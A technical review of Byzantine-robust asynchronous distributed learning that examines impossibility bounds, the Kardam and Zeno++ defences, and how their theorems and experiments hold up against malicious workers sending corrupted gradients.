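El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) prove in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* that every possible method needs an honest majority among the updates it receives, which counting alone does not prove. They study machines that learn together without a server, where the attacker can delay honest messages for any finite time but cannot forge a sender's identity. They show that learning is then equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement, in which the honest machines must end up with nearly the same vector, close to the average of their starting vectors. No algorithm solves this problem when n ≤ 3f. They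 state that their lower bounds also hold with a trusted server and call the adaptation straightforward.

In the proof, a server waits for n − f updates and receives n − 2f identical ones. The other f may all be malicious, so a method that is exact whenever honest workers agree must return the repeated vector. With nine workers, three of them malicious, the server waits for six updates and may receive three equal to 0 and three equal to 1. The method would then have to return both, which is impossible.

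The limit appears in the requirements of asynchronous methods. ByzSGD waits for between 2f + 1 and n − f gradients, which is possible only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Kardam's main convergence theorem requires n ≥ 3f + 2.

Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a more favourable number in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, where they say their method, Catalyst, needs at least 2f + 1 clients. Its server updates the model once it has 2f + 1 updates computed on the newest version. With exactly 2f + 1 clients, the server needs an update from every client, including the malicious ones. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that Catalyst then behaves like a synchronous algorithm. Because the algorithm has no deadline, a single silent client would then stop training.

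The figure of 2f + 1 therefore assumes that malicious clients always reply, but the paper's threat model lets them behave arbitrarily. A comment in the pseudocode gives the number of updates to wait for as "between 2f+1 and N-f", where N is the number of clients. This range again requires N to be at least 3f + 1.

The same assumption affects one of the paper's experiments. Cox and colleagues trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 60 clients, and found that Catalyst's accuracy hardly changed when they raised the malicious share to about 45%. At that share, 27 clients are malicious and 33 are honest, but the server needs 55 updates per step, so at least 22 must come from attackers. The attackers in the test did send updates, which were gradients multiplied by −10. Once 20 or more clients were malicious, they could have stopped training by sending nothing.

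### When honest workers disagree

Even with enough honest workers and no delays, a server cannot always find the best model if the workers hold different data. Suppose all ten workers report, and x = 0 is best for the data of eight and x = 1 for the data of the other two. If those two are the attackers, the best model for the honest workers is x = 0. If the attackers are two of the eight, x = 0 is best for six honest workers and x = 1 for the other two, so the best model for all the honest workers is x = 0.25 (with the quadratic losses used before). The server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever it returns is off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

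Delay makes this worse. Suppose two of ten workers are malicious, and an asynchronous server that waits for eight updates receives six that favour 0 and two that favour 1. The two that favour 1 may be the malicious ones, and all the honest workers may favour 0, so a method that is exact whenever honest workers agree has to return 0. But the six may include both attackers, and the two missing workers may be honest and favour 1. Four honest workers would then favour each value, and the best model would be 0.5, but the method would still return 0 because it received the same updates.

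The general result of El-Mhamdi and colleagues gives the same number. Let K be the largest difference between the true gradients of any two honest workers on the same model, and m the number of updates the server waits for. No method can guarantee a final gradient shorter than (n + f − m)/(n − f) times K. In the example, this bound is 0.5 K when m = 8 and 0.25 K when the server waits for all ten workers. With m = n − f, the most updates an asynchronous server can count on receiving, the unavoidable error is exactly twice that of a synchronous one. The bound holds even for losses with Lipschitz gradients and limited sampling noise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that methods that filter out outliers may exclude minorities whose views differ greatly from the rest.

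More recent lower bounds describe the synchronous case in greater detail. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, measure disagreement with two numbers, D and B. For every model x, they assume that the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean is at most

D² + B²‖∇f(x)‖².

D describes the disagreement that remains where the mean gradient is zero, and B sets how much it can grow with the gradient. Another assumption is that the server combines updates by a rule whose squared error is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for two attackers among ten workers.

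Ruan and colleagues prove that, for robust SGD with such rules, the squared gradient cannot in general fall below a constant times

κD²/(1 − κB²).

With κ = 1/3, this is D²/3 if B = 0 and D²/2 if B = 1. They also assume Lipschitz gradients and independent, unbiased sampling noise with bounded variance. In plain SGD, this noise adds a similar error. If each worker sends momentum, a running average of its gradients, the error from noise disappears but the error from differing data remains. Momentum is harder to use in asynchronous training because it accumulates stale gradients.

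*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) contains a matching result for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The gradient's length stays at or above the order of √(ρδ) ζ, where δ is the malicious share of workers, ζ measures how much honest gradients differ, and ρ depends on the aggregation rule. Squaring this bound gives an error of the same form as κD².

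Disagreement also lowers the number of attackers that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that, under the same two-number condition, meaningful guarantees are impossible once the malicious share reaches 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the familiar one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1, and one sixth when B = 2. When B = 2, two attackers among ten workers are therefore too many, even without delay.

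These three works assume synchronous training, and Ruan and colleagues exclude servers that hold trusted data. The bounds from all three still apply to an asynchronous server that uses the same kind of rule, because such a server must also work when every message arrives promptly. Unlike the 2020 bound, they do not measure the additional harm from delay. No newer asynchronous counterpart to the 2020 bound seems to have appeared.

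### What each assumption makes possible

The server can limit how often each worker sends updates, or count workers, only if it knows who sent each update. Xie and colleagues object that a Byzantine worker can also lie about its identity. If an attacker can send updates under other names or register new clients at will, one machine can pass for many and get around a per-worker limit. Both papers led by El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming authenticated senders.

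Researchers can assume that the attacker limits how often it sends updates, rather than enforce a limit. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) requires the malicious share of updates to stay at or below a fixed value under one half throughout training. Read literally, this means that the first two updates must be honest. An attacker who sends a flood of updates violates the assumption. Under it, Dahan and Levy prove that the error shrinks towards zero as honest updates accumulate, provided that the loss is convex, the data are identically distributed and each worker's delays vary only within limits.

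| Assumption | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded delay | The server can treat silence after a deadline as a fault, so n > 2f can be enough instead of n > 3f | An attacker can still flood a server that applies every update on arrival |
| Limited frequency, or limited total weight per worker | A fast attacker cannot control the whole run, even if honest delays have no upper limit | The server depends on slow workers to make progress, and each accepted update may still be harmful |
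| Known identities | The server can enforce limits per worker and count how many different workers have reported | Identity reveals nothing about whether an update is honest |
| Trusted data | The server can judge a single update by itself, with any number of attackers, any worker delay and anonymous senders | The check is only as good as the match between the server's data and the workers' data |
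| Similar data | Honest gradients on the same model agree apart from noise, and the unavoidable error shrinks with the remaining differences | Staleness can still make honest updates disagree, and flooding is still possible |

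## Can a worker be judged by how fast its gradients change?

A server that receives updates one at a time has no batch to compare them with, but it can compare each update with earlier ones. Kardam, a defence that Damaskinos and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two filters. The Lipschitz filter rejects an update if the worker's gradient has changed too much relative to the change in the model. The frequency filter stops a few workers from supplying most of the accepted updates. Neither filter needs trusted data. Kardam also shrinks late updates, as a later section explains. But when other researchers tested Kardam under attack, it rejected honest updates about as often as malicious ones.

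### The Lipschitz filter

If L = 1 and the model has moved by 0.1, the true gradient can have changed by at most 0.1. A worker whose gradient changes far more than that is suspicious. The server does not know L, so Kardam uses the workers' gradients to estimate how fast honest ones change. The operator chooses f in advance, as an upper limit on the number of malicious workers. When worker p sends a gradient g_p, the filter works in four steps:

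1. Worker p's own coefficient is the distance between g_p and its previous gradient, divided by the distance between the two versions of the model on which it computed them.
2. The server takes the (n − f)/n quantile of all n workers' own coefficients as its threshold. With n = 10 and f = 2, this is the eighth smallest.
3. The server computes a second coefficient for g_p, which is ‖g_p − g_q‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖. Here g_q is the last gradient it accepted, and the denominator is the distance that g_q moved the model.
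4. If the second coefficient is no higher than the threshold, g_p goes on to the frequency filter. Otherwise the server rejects it.

Suppose the loss is x²/2, the learning rate η is 0.1, and there is no sampling noise. At x = 1 the server accepts a gradient of 1, which moves the model to 0.9. A fresh honest gradient is then 0.9. The gradient has changed by 0.1 while the model has moved by 0.1, so its coefficient is 1. The workers' own coefficients are also 1 on this loss, so the server accepts the gradient. An attacker that multiplies its gradient by −10 sends −9, which differs from the last accepted gradient by 10. The server rejects it because its coefficient is 100.

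Attackers can lie about their own coefficients, but this gains them little if there are at most f of them. Suppose two of ten workers are attackers, so the threshold is the eighth smallest coefficient. If the attackers report very high values, the threshold is the largest honest coefficient. If they report very low values, it is the sixth smallest honest one. Either way, it stays within the range of honest coefficients. The server keeps a coefficient for each worker, so this protection requires it to know who sent each update.

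Damaskinos and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, because the filter needs only a few distances and a quantile of n numbers. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* later reported that training with Kardam took about 30% longer than plain asynchronous SGD for the same number of passes through the data.

### Why honest workers can fail the test

A worker's own coefficient measures change over all the movement between two of its reports, while the server's coefficient measures change over only the last movement. This difference could cause false rejections when gradients are noisy. The following example is an inference from the formulas, and Damaskinos and colleagues do not report such an effect.

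Suppose ten workers report equally often, each accepted update moves the model by 0.1, and sampling noise makes any two honest gradients differ by about 1. The server divides this difference by 0.1, which gives a typical honest update a coefficient of about 10. Between two reports from the same worker, the model moves about ten times. If all ten movements point the same way, the model travels a distance of 1, and the same noise gives the worker a coefficient near 1. The threshold is then also near 1, so a typical honest update exceeds it by a factor of ten and fails. If the movements point in random directions, the model travels only about 0.3 and the threshold rises to about 3, but honest updates still fail.

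The mismatch shrinks as rejections accumulate. Each rejection leaves the model unchanged, so the versions a worker receives are closer together. This raises the worker's coefficient, and the threshold rises with it. If a worker receives the same version twice, the coefficient's denominator is zero, which the definition does not cover.

Differences in data can have a similar effect. A worker's own coefficient compares two gradients from the same data, but the server's coefficient usually compares gradients from two different workers. If the workers' data differ, their gradients differ even on the same model, and only the server's coefficient includes that difference. Kardam's proofs avoid the problem by assuming that every honest gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient.

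Staleness can also make an honest worker fail this test even when its gradients have no noise. In the three-worker run from the first section, C's gradient of 4 arrived just after the server had applied A's gradient of −1.5, which moved the model by 0.75. C's coefficient would be 5.5 / 0.75, or about 7.3, although L is 1 and A's coefficients are all 1. A threshold of 1 would have rejected C's update, which would have helped in this run because that update did the most damage. But if C were always this late and held data that no other worker had, the model would never learn from those data.

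Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject some honest workers, and they write on their conference poster that "asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behavior". A fast worker may be the first to reach a part of the loss where gradients change quickly, and a slow worker may still be sending gradients from such a part after the others have left it.

### The frequency filter

The Lipschitz filter does not prevent flooding, since a fast attacker could send many updates that each differ only slightly from the one before. Because of the impossibility result in the previous section, Kardam also limits successive updates from one worker. The server keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2f accepted updates. When a new update passes the Lipschitz filter, the server adds its sender to the list, which then has 2f + 1 entries. If any f workers together account for more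 than f of these entries, the server rejects the update.

In effect, this rule requires all 2f + 1 updates to come from different workers. Suppose one worker appeared twice. If the list has at least f different workers, that worker and any f − 1 of the others fill at least 2 + (f − 1) = f + 1 places, which breaks the rule. If the list has fewer than f different workers, they fill all 2f + 1 places between them, which also breaks it. Conversely, a list of 2f + 1 different workers always satisfies the rule, since any f of them fill exactly f places.

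After the server accepts an update from a worker, it accepts no more from that worker until it has accepted updates from 2f others. At most f of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted updates can therefore be malicious, and at least f + 1 are honest, however fast the attackers are. Damaskinos and colleagues prove this in Lemma 1.

Limiting how often the server accepts each worker's updates makes fast honest workers wait for slow ones. Suppose there are ten honest workers and f = 3, so any seven consecutive accepted updates must come from seven different workers. Six workers send one update per second, and the other four send one per minute. Every seven consecutive accepted updates must then include at least one from the four slow workers, who together send four per minute. The server can therefore accept at most 28 of the 364 updates it receives each minute, so it rejects at least 92% of them even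 with no attacker present.

Updates are lost even when all workers are equally fast. If ten such workers report in random order, six of them are on the list at any time, so only 40% of updates come from workers off the list. If the workers always reported in the same fixed order, no updates would be lost.

Attackers can make matters worse by sending no updates. If three of the ten workers stop reporting, the other seven must take turns in a fixed order. The server rejects any update that arrives out of turn, so every worker is limited to the speed of the slowest. In a footnote, Damaskinos and colleagues call this a randomly shuffled round-robin schedule and leave open how far the filter is "too harsh for asynchronous schemes". Bouhata and colleagues state without qualification in their survey that it is too harsh.

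### How many updates should pass?

Theorem 1 of the Kardam paper gives limits on the share of updates that pass the Lipschitz filter:

(n − 2f)/(n − f) ≤ share that passes ≤ (n − f)/n.

For n = 10 and f = 3, this is between 57% and 70%. The upper limit applies to a system without attackers, where the filter accepts the seven workers with the lowest coefficients and rejects the other three.

The lower limit comes from an attack in which malicious workers send gradients that barely change, chosen so that they hardly move the model. These gradients have tiny coefficients, so they always pass. Three attackers then take three of the seven places below the threshold, which leaves four places for the seven honest workers, so 4/7, or 57%, of honest updates pass. The theorem defines the share as a fraction of all updates delivered, which would give 4/10 if everyone reports equally often. The attackers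 are 30% of the workers and supply 43% of the accepted updates.

The attack could do more harm if the malicious workers then stop sending gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues argue in their supplement that training would continue, because at least 2f + 1 honest workers remain. That is just enough for the frequency filter, but only if the Lipschitz filter lets all of them through in turn. Suppose three of eleven workers are malicious, and they send a few barely changing gradients before they stop. If the server keeps their last coefficients, the threshold is the eighth smallest of the eleven coefficients, which is the fifth smallest among the eight honest workers. If the same three honest workers stay above it, only five workers can pass the Lipschitz filter, but the frequency filter needs seven, so training stops. Sampling noise would probably change which honest workers are above the threshold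 often enough to turn the stop into a long delay, but the supplement's argument does not establish this.

The paper's measurements do not fit Theorem 1, under which Kardam must drop at least f/n of the gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues tested ten workers with f = 3, no attackers and simulated delays, so the minimum was 30%. Kardam dropped 27.9% with one way of shrinking late updates and 19.6% with another. The researchers call these figures "aligned with our theoretical bound". In the abstract, they instead claim that the slowdown is less than f/n, which is consistent with these measurements but conflicts with the theorem.

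The discrepancy probably arises because the proof does not describe the filter exactly. It assumes that the server rejects the f workers with the highest coefficients. The actual filter compares the server's coefficient, a different number, with the quantile of the workers' coefficients, so the share of updates below that threshold need not be 70%. It could be higher, as in this test, or far lower, as in the noise example.

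The drops are also surprisingly low given the frequency filter, which would have rejected 60% of updates from equally fast workers reporting in random order. Either the simulated workers reported nearly in rotation, or the drops include only updates that the Lipschitz filter rejected.

### Do the accepted updates point the right way?

Theorem 3, the main guarantee, requires n to be greater than 3f + 1 and applies after a start-up period, which larger batches shorten. Under these conditions, the average accepted update lies within an angle α of the true gradient, where sin α is roughly the size of the sampling noise divided by the length of the true gradient. If the gradient is twice as long as the noise, α is about 30 degrees, and each step leads downhill on average. The guarantee weakens as the gradient shrinks near a minimum, and it no longer holds once the noise is at least as large as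 the gradient.

The condition on n is stricter in Theorem 3 than in the paper's abstract and poster. According to the abstract, the method is resilient when a third of the workers are Byzantine, and the condition on the poster is f ≤ n/3. With ten workers, the poster's condition allows three attackers, but Theorem 3 allows only two, because 10 is not greater than 3 × 3 + 1. Most of the paper's experiments use n = 10 and f = 3, which is one worker fewer than the theorem requires.

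The proof works backwards from the newest accepted update. At most f malicious updates can come in a row, so at least one of the last f + 1 accepted updates is honest. The Lipschitz filter limits how much each accepted gradient can differ from the one before it, so the newest gradient cannot be far from that honest one. The proof in the supplement bounds each difference by L times the distance the model moved. As the learning rate falls towards zero, so do this distance and the drift between the two gradients.

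That step is sound if gradients contain no sampling noise, because every honest coefficient is then at most L and the threshold lies among the honest coefficients. With noise, the threshold can be much higher than L. As the learning rate falls, the model moves less but the noise does not shrink, so the coefficients and the threshold grow. The product of threshold and distance therefore need not approach zero, and the proof does not address this.

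A higher threshold lets an attacker change the gradient more. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and each update moves the model by 0.1. With a threshold of 1, an accepted gradient can differ from the previous one by 0.1, so an attacker that keeps the length the same can turn its direction by about 6 degrees. With a threshold of 10, which the honest workers in the noise example would need to pass, the attacker can turn it by 60 degrees. Two attackers in a row can turn it by 120 degrees, so the second step leads uphill. A correct gradient would now differ from the last accepted one by 1.7 and have a coefficient of 17, so the server would reject it. Because the filter compares each gradient with the last accepted one, accepting a malicious gradient makes it easier for other malicious gradients to pass and harder for correct ones.

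A second gap in the proof concerns delay. The proof treats an accepted honest gradient as an unbiased estimate of the true gradient at the model version to which the server applies the update. But under the paper's first assumption, the gradient is unbiased for the version the worker used to compute it. If delays were limited, a falling learning rate would bring the two versions together. Kardam's setting has no limit on delay, so they can stay far apart.

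Theorem 4 also bounds the average squared gradient over a whole run. The terms of this bound that do not shrink with more training add up to (s + LR)², where s is the size of the sampling noise and R is the distance from x = 0 within which the proof confines the model. If the minimum lies at x = 0, no gradient within that distance can be longer than LR, so the bound holds for any run that stays in the region, whether or not it makes progress. This guarantee is much weaker than the Byzantine resilience defined in the previous section, which requires the gradient to converge to zero.

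El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, who had both worked on Kardam, later reused its Lipschitz filter in LiuBei, a synchronous system in which some servers may be malicious too (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019, *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*). Each worker downloads a model from one of several servers and checks how fast its own gradient changes as a result. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a malicious server can pass this check with a carefully made model that is arbitrarily far from the correct ones. LiuBei therefore adds a second filter, which limits the distance between a downloaded model and the worker's own estimate of it. Kardam has no comparable limit on how far an update may move the model. SecureAFL, described in a later section, also combines a Lipschitz test with other checks.

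### Tests under attack

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam against one attack, in which three of ten workers multiplied their gradients by −10. Kardam rejected 100% of the malicious updates. They considered experiments with attacks mostly illustrative, because nobody can test every possible attack, and otherwise relied on their proofs. The 100% figure is the only result Damaskinos and colleagues report on resisting attackers, as Xie and colleagues point out, and a server that rejected every update would achieve it too.

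Xie and colleagues compared Zeno++ with Kardam. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and drew each simulated delay at random between zero and a fixed maximum. Four or eight of the workers multiplied their gradients by −10. Kardam again rejected all the malicious updates, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. Training was so slow that the model ended up worse than one trained only on the 2,500 clean images the server held for Zeno++.

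This test exceeded Kardam's stated limit, since Theorem 3 allows at most two attackers among ten workers. Xie and colleagues explain the result differently. They say that Kardam assumes any 2f + 1 updates received in a row include at least f + 1 honest ones, and that their test did not guarantee this. But Lemma 1 is about accepted updates, and the frequency filter itself enforces an honest majority among them. The filter doesn't depend on arrival order. It requires only that at most f workers are malicious and that the server can tell workers apart.

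The choice of f could explain part of the 99%. In their test without an attack, Xie and colleagues set f = 2. If they kept that value with four attackers, the threshold was the eighth smallest coefficient, and only six workers were honest. An attacker that multiplies its gradients by −10 also multiplies its coefficient by ten, so an attacker's coefficient would have set the threshold. If they instead set f to the true number of attackers, the frequency filter would have needed nine different workers in a row for f = 4 and seventeen for f = 8. Seventeen is impossible with only ten workers, so for f = 8 the server would have accepted at most ten updates in the whole run.

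A test with fewer attackers avoids this objection. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* reports a run on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, each with its own graphics processor and an artificial delay. Three workers multiplied their gradients by −10. With Kardam's f set to 3, 8 and 14, the paper reports how many of the 307,530 honest and 34,170 malicious updates each filter rejected.

| Assumed f | Malicious workers | Lipschitz filter: honest / malicious rejected | Frequency filter: honest / malicious rejected | Total: honest / malicious rejected |
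|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 41.0% / 40.3% | 10.2% / 10.8% | 51.1% / 51.1% |
| 8 | 3 | 28.3% / 28.1% | 28.3% / 28.4% | 56.5% / 56.4% |
| 14 | 3 | 3.9% / 4.3% | 85.1% / 84.8% | 89.1% / 89.1% |

For f = 3 and f = 8, the number of workers satisfies Theorem 3, since 30 is greater than 10 and 25. The training data were also spread randomly and equally. Yet Kardam could not tell honest gradients from malicious ones at any setting. The paper concludes that Kardam rejects honest gradients in order to remove the malicious ones, but the result in the table is worse than that, since about half the malicious updates got through at f = 3.

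The equal acceptance rates explain why training failed. If the server accepts the same share of updates from both groups, three attackers who each send updates ten times as large in the opposite direction outweigh 27 honest workers by 30 to 27 on average. The model then moves toward higher loss, just as it would without a filter. Kardam did not converge at any of the three settings, and it diverged in a separate test on a language model. Without an attack, it trained about as fast as plain asynchronous SGD but was slightly less accurate.

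The frequency filter's equal rates are expected, because it ignores what an update contains and the malicious workers reported about as often as the others. Its rejection rates are also close to those expected from its rule. With 30 equally fast workers reporting in random order, it should reject 2f/30 of the updates that reach it, or 20%, 53% and 93% for the three settings. It actually rejected 17%, 39% and 89% of the honest updates that had passed the Lipschitz filter.

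The Lipschitz filter's results are harder to explain. It should have given a gradient multiplied by −10 a far higher coefficient than an honest one. A single accepted malicious update may have made the honest ones that followed look wrong, as described above. The filter's rejection rate also fell as f rose, although a higher f lowers the quantile and should make the filter stricter. The mismatch between the two coefficients could explain this. The server accepted about 15 updates between two reports from the same worker at f = 3, but only about three at f = 14, so the two coefficients covered more similar distances at the higher f. The paper tests neither explanation.

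This test may not have fully met the conditions of Kardam's theorem. Theorem 3 requires the noise to be smaller than the gradient, and smaller batches give noisier gradients. This test used batches of 25 images, compared with 100 in Kardam's own experiments and 128 in those of Xie and colleagues. The theorem also assumes an endless run with a learning rate that falls towards zero, which no experiment can reproduce. The learning rate here was 0.1 for the first half of the run, then 0.01 and finally 0.001, while Kardam's experiments used a base rate of 0.0015. The three tests differ in batch size, learning rate, number of workers and type of delay, so they do not show why Kardam rejected every malicious update in two of them and only half in the third.

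## Can the server check each update against data it trusts?

A server that holds some clean data can compute a gradient on it and use that gradient as a reference for checking each update. It then doesn't need to collect a batch of updates, rely on an honest majority or know who sent each update. Two defences work this way. Zeno++ checks an update's direction and then sets its length, while AFLGuard checks how far the update is from the reference. In tests, both kept training going under attacks that ruined unprotected models, but their theorems guarantee almost nothing at the settings used in those tests.

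### Zeno++: would the update lower the loss?

Xie and colleagues start from a slower method, Zeno+, which gives each update g a descent score:

score = f_s(x) − f_s(x − ηg) − ρ‖g‖².

Here x is the current model and f_s is the average loss on a random batch of trusted data. The first two terms measure how far that loss would fall if the server applied g. The last term penalises large updates, and the operator chooses its weight ρ. The server accepts g if the score is at least −ηε. The operator also chooses ε, which allows a small rise in the loss.

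For example, suppose the loss is x²/2, with x = 4, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. An honest gradient of 4 would lower the loss from 8 to 6.48, giving a score of about 1.49. The reversed gradient, −4, would raise the loss to 9.68, giving a score of about −1.71. This is far below the threshold of −0.01, so the server rejects the update.

Zeno+ has to evaluate the loss at a new point for every update, and Xie and colleagues considered it too slow to test. Zeno++ saves work by treating the loss as a straight line over the length of one step. The fall in loss is then about η⟨v, g⟩, where v is the gradient of f_s and ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. In the example this gives 1.6 instead of the exact 1.52. Zeno++ also reuses the same v for several updates:

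1. The server keeps a reference gradient v, computed on trusted data at a recent version of the model.
2. When an update arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v without changing its direction. The result is g.
3. The server accepts g if η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −ηε, and otherwise discards it.
4. After accepting g, it sets x_{t+1} = x_t − ηg.
5. It recomputes v in the background on a new random batch, either when it is idle after a model change or after every k accepted updates. Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of workers.

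Because of the rescaling, an attacker gains nothing by sending a very long update, so multiplying a gradient by −10 does no more harm than multiplying it by −1. But the rescaling also discards information from honest workers. If the model already fits a worker's data well, that worker's gradient is short, and the server stretches it to the same length as the other workers' gradients.

Reusing v keeps the server's work low. With batches of 128 examples and k = 10, the server computes an average of 12.8 example gradients per accepted update. Xie and colleagues say this is much less than a worker's load, but the server handles updates from all ten workers in the time one worker takes to compute a gradient. If it accepted half of them, it would compute 64 example gradients while each worker computed 128.

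An old reference can also make the server accept harmful updates and reject useful ones. In the example, v is 4 at x = 4, so each accepted update moves the model by 0.4, and ten of them bring it to the minimum at 0. If k were 20, attackers could keep sending positive updates and push the model past the minimum to −4. The server would reject honest workers' corrections because they point against the outdated v. In Fang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, Zeno++ withstood an attack adapted from a general method only while the reference was at most 80 versions old, whereas AFLGuard's error barely changed with references up to 200 versions old.

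### Which directions pass?

Zeno++ makes g and v equally long, so its test depends only on the length of v and the angle θ between the two vectors. The inner product ⟨v, g⟩ is ‖v‖² cos θ, and dividing the test by η‖v‖² gives

cos θ ≥ ρ/η − ε/‖v‖².

Xie and colleagues write the test differently, but this form makes the role of their settings easier to see. On CIFAR-10 they used η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, so an update passes if cos θ is at least 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖².

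| ‖v‖² | Smallest cos θ that passes | Largest angle that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 89° |
| 5 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | −0.08 | 95° |
| 0.2 | −0.48 | 119° |
| below about 0.098 | none | 180° |

When ‖v‖ falls below about 0.31, the server accepts updates in every direction, including the exact reverse of v. The rescaling still limits the damage because it caps the length of each step at η‖v‖. By the straight-line estimate, an accepted update can raise the trusted loss by at most ηε, or 0.01.

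In the flooding example, two attackers sent 20 of every 28 updates and, without a filter, drove the loss up without limit. Under Zeno++ with these settings, a fresh reference and the loss x²/2, the server rejects reversed gradients until the model is within 0.31 of the minimum. The attackers can hold the model at that distance but cannot push it further out. If the model has two or more parameters, they can instead send gradients at the most harmful angle that still passes the check, and hold the model about 0.5 from the minimum.

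### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Xie and colleagues prove two theorems about the true loss f, both for any number of malicious workers and any worker delay. They assume that

- the gradients of f and f_s have Lipschitz constant L, and η is below both 1 and 1/L,
- no squared gradient of f or f_s exceeds V₁,
- the squared length of the trusted gradient never falls below V₂, which is greater than zero,
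- the expected squared distance between the trusted gradient and the true one is at most V₃,
- v is at most k versions old.

Theorem 2 applies to losses of any shape that meet these conditions. It requires ρ ≥ α√η V₁/V₂ for some positive constant α. After T accepted updates, the average squared gradient is then at most

(f(x₀) − f(x*)) / (α√η T) + (√η/α) · O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε),

where x* is the best model and O hides constant factors. The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second depends on η, and Xie and colleagues make it shrink too by setting η = 1/(LT), which gives a total of order 1/(α√T). On this reading, a long enough run with a small enough learning rate brings the gradient as close to zero as desired.

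The condition on ρ rules this out. If ρ is at least α√η V₁/V₂, an update can pass only if

cos θ ≥ αV₁/(V₂√η) − ε/‖v‖².

The first term on the right grows without limit as η shrinks, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Suppose α = 0.1, ε = 0, L = 1 and V₁ = V₂, the most favourable case. An update can then pass only if η is at least 0.01, so setting η = 1/T limits T, the number of accepted updates, to 100. If T is larger, the server rejects every update, even a perfect gradient. The theorem is still true, but it describes only what happens after T acceptances, which such a run never reaches.

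Shrinking α together with √η would let updates through, but the second term of the bound would then stop shrinking. For any update to pass, √η/α must be at least V₁/(V₂ + ε). The proof shows what O hides, and the hidden terms include V₁/2 and ε. The second term is therefore at least

V₁(V₁/2 + ε)/(V₂ + ε) ≥ V₁/2.

The theorem assumes that no squared gradient exceeds V₁, so at best it excludes the upper half of the range that its assumptions allow. Xie and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows directly from their formulas.

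Theorem 1 has the same problem. It covers losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Its bound on the remaining loss is always at least half the largest remaining loss that its assumptions allow. The assumptions also contradict one another if they are meant to hold everywhere, because they require the gradient to be at least V₂ in size, but a smooth loss of this kind has a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Xie and colleagues suggest adding examples to the batch whenever its gradient is zero.

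The wording of the theorems changed between versions of the paper. In an early version, Xie and colleagues write that the algorithm "converges to a global optimum" in Theorem 1 and to a critical point in Theorem 2. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, they write only that it "has the error bound", though they keep the result for η = 1/(LT). In another version, apparently a later one, they omit that result from Theorem 2 and explain in new remarks that T counts only accepted updates, that no analysis exists of how many updates pass, and that the bounds hold even if attackers prevent every honest update from reaching the server.

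The idea behind Zeno++ is sounder than these theorems. Suppose the operator sets ρ = cη for a fixed c, and v is off by at most a fraction δ of its own length. The Lipschitz condition then implies that each accepted update lowers the true loss by at least

η(c − δ − Lη/2)‖v‖² − ηε.

Training makes progress as long as c exceeds δ + Lη/2 and v is long enough to outweigh ε. With c = 0.5 and a small η, the reference can be off by almost half its length. But honest updates must then lie within about 60 degrees of v, and noisy gradients often fall outside that range.

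The CIFAR-10 settings are at the other extreme, with c only 0.02. The reference would have to be accurate to within 2% of its length, which is unlikely for a gradient from 128 images. L would also have to be below 0.4. With L = 1 and a perfect reference, an attacker can send updates at almost a right angle to v and move the model 0.3% further from the minimum each time. A single exact honest update undoes about 35 malicious ones, but if no honest updates arrive, the model keeps moving away.

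### Tests on CIFAR-10 and the cost in honest updates

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions as Kardam. They took the 2,500 trusted images from the 50,000 training images and divided the rest at random among ten workers. The maximum delay was 5, 10 or 15, and zero, four or eight of the workers were malicious. Each run lasted 200 passes through the data, and the results are averages over ten runs.

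With four malicious workers, training with Zeno++ was slightly slower than unprotected training with no attack. With eight, it was slower still but made reasonable progress, while unprotected training failed. The main drawback was that Zeno++ also rejected honest updates.

| Malicious workers | Maximum delay | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 47.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 49.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 47.9% |
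| 4 | 15 | 56.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 52.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 60.5% |

Zeno++ discarded almost half of the honest updates even when delays were short and nobody attacked. Longer delays and more attackers raised the rate, but most of the rejections have another cause. Sampling noise could explain them. A gradient computed from 128 images is very noisy, and in a model with many thousands of parameters, two independent noise vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. If noise dominates both the worker's gradient and v, the angle between them is close to 90 degrees. These settings also place the limit there, so small chance differences decide whether an honest update passes.

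A filter that rejected half of all updates at random would also reject about half of the honest ones, so the rejection rate alone does not show that Zeno++ can tell good updates from bad ones. The training results do show this, because eight of the ten workers sent reversed gradients and a random filter would have let the loss rise. Xie and colleagues say that Zeno++ removes most harmful gradients but give no figure. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because a reversed gradient that passes with a positive cosine points in a direction that lowers the loss on the server's data, so it may help training even though its sender meant harm.

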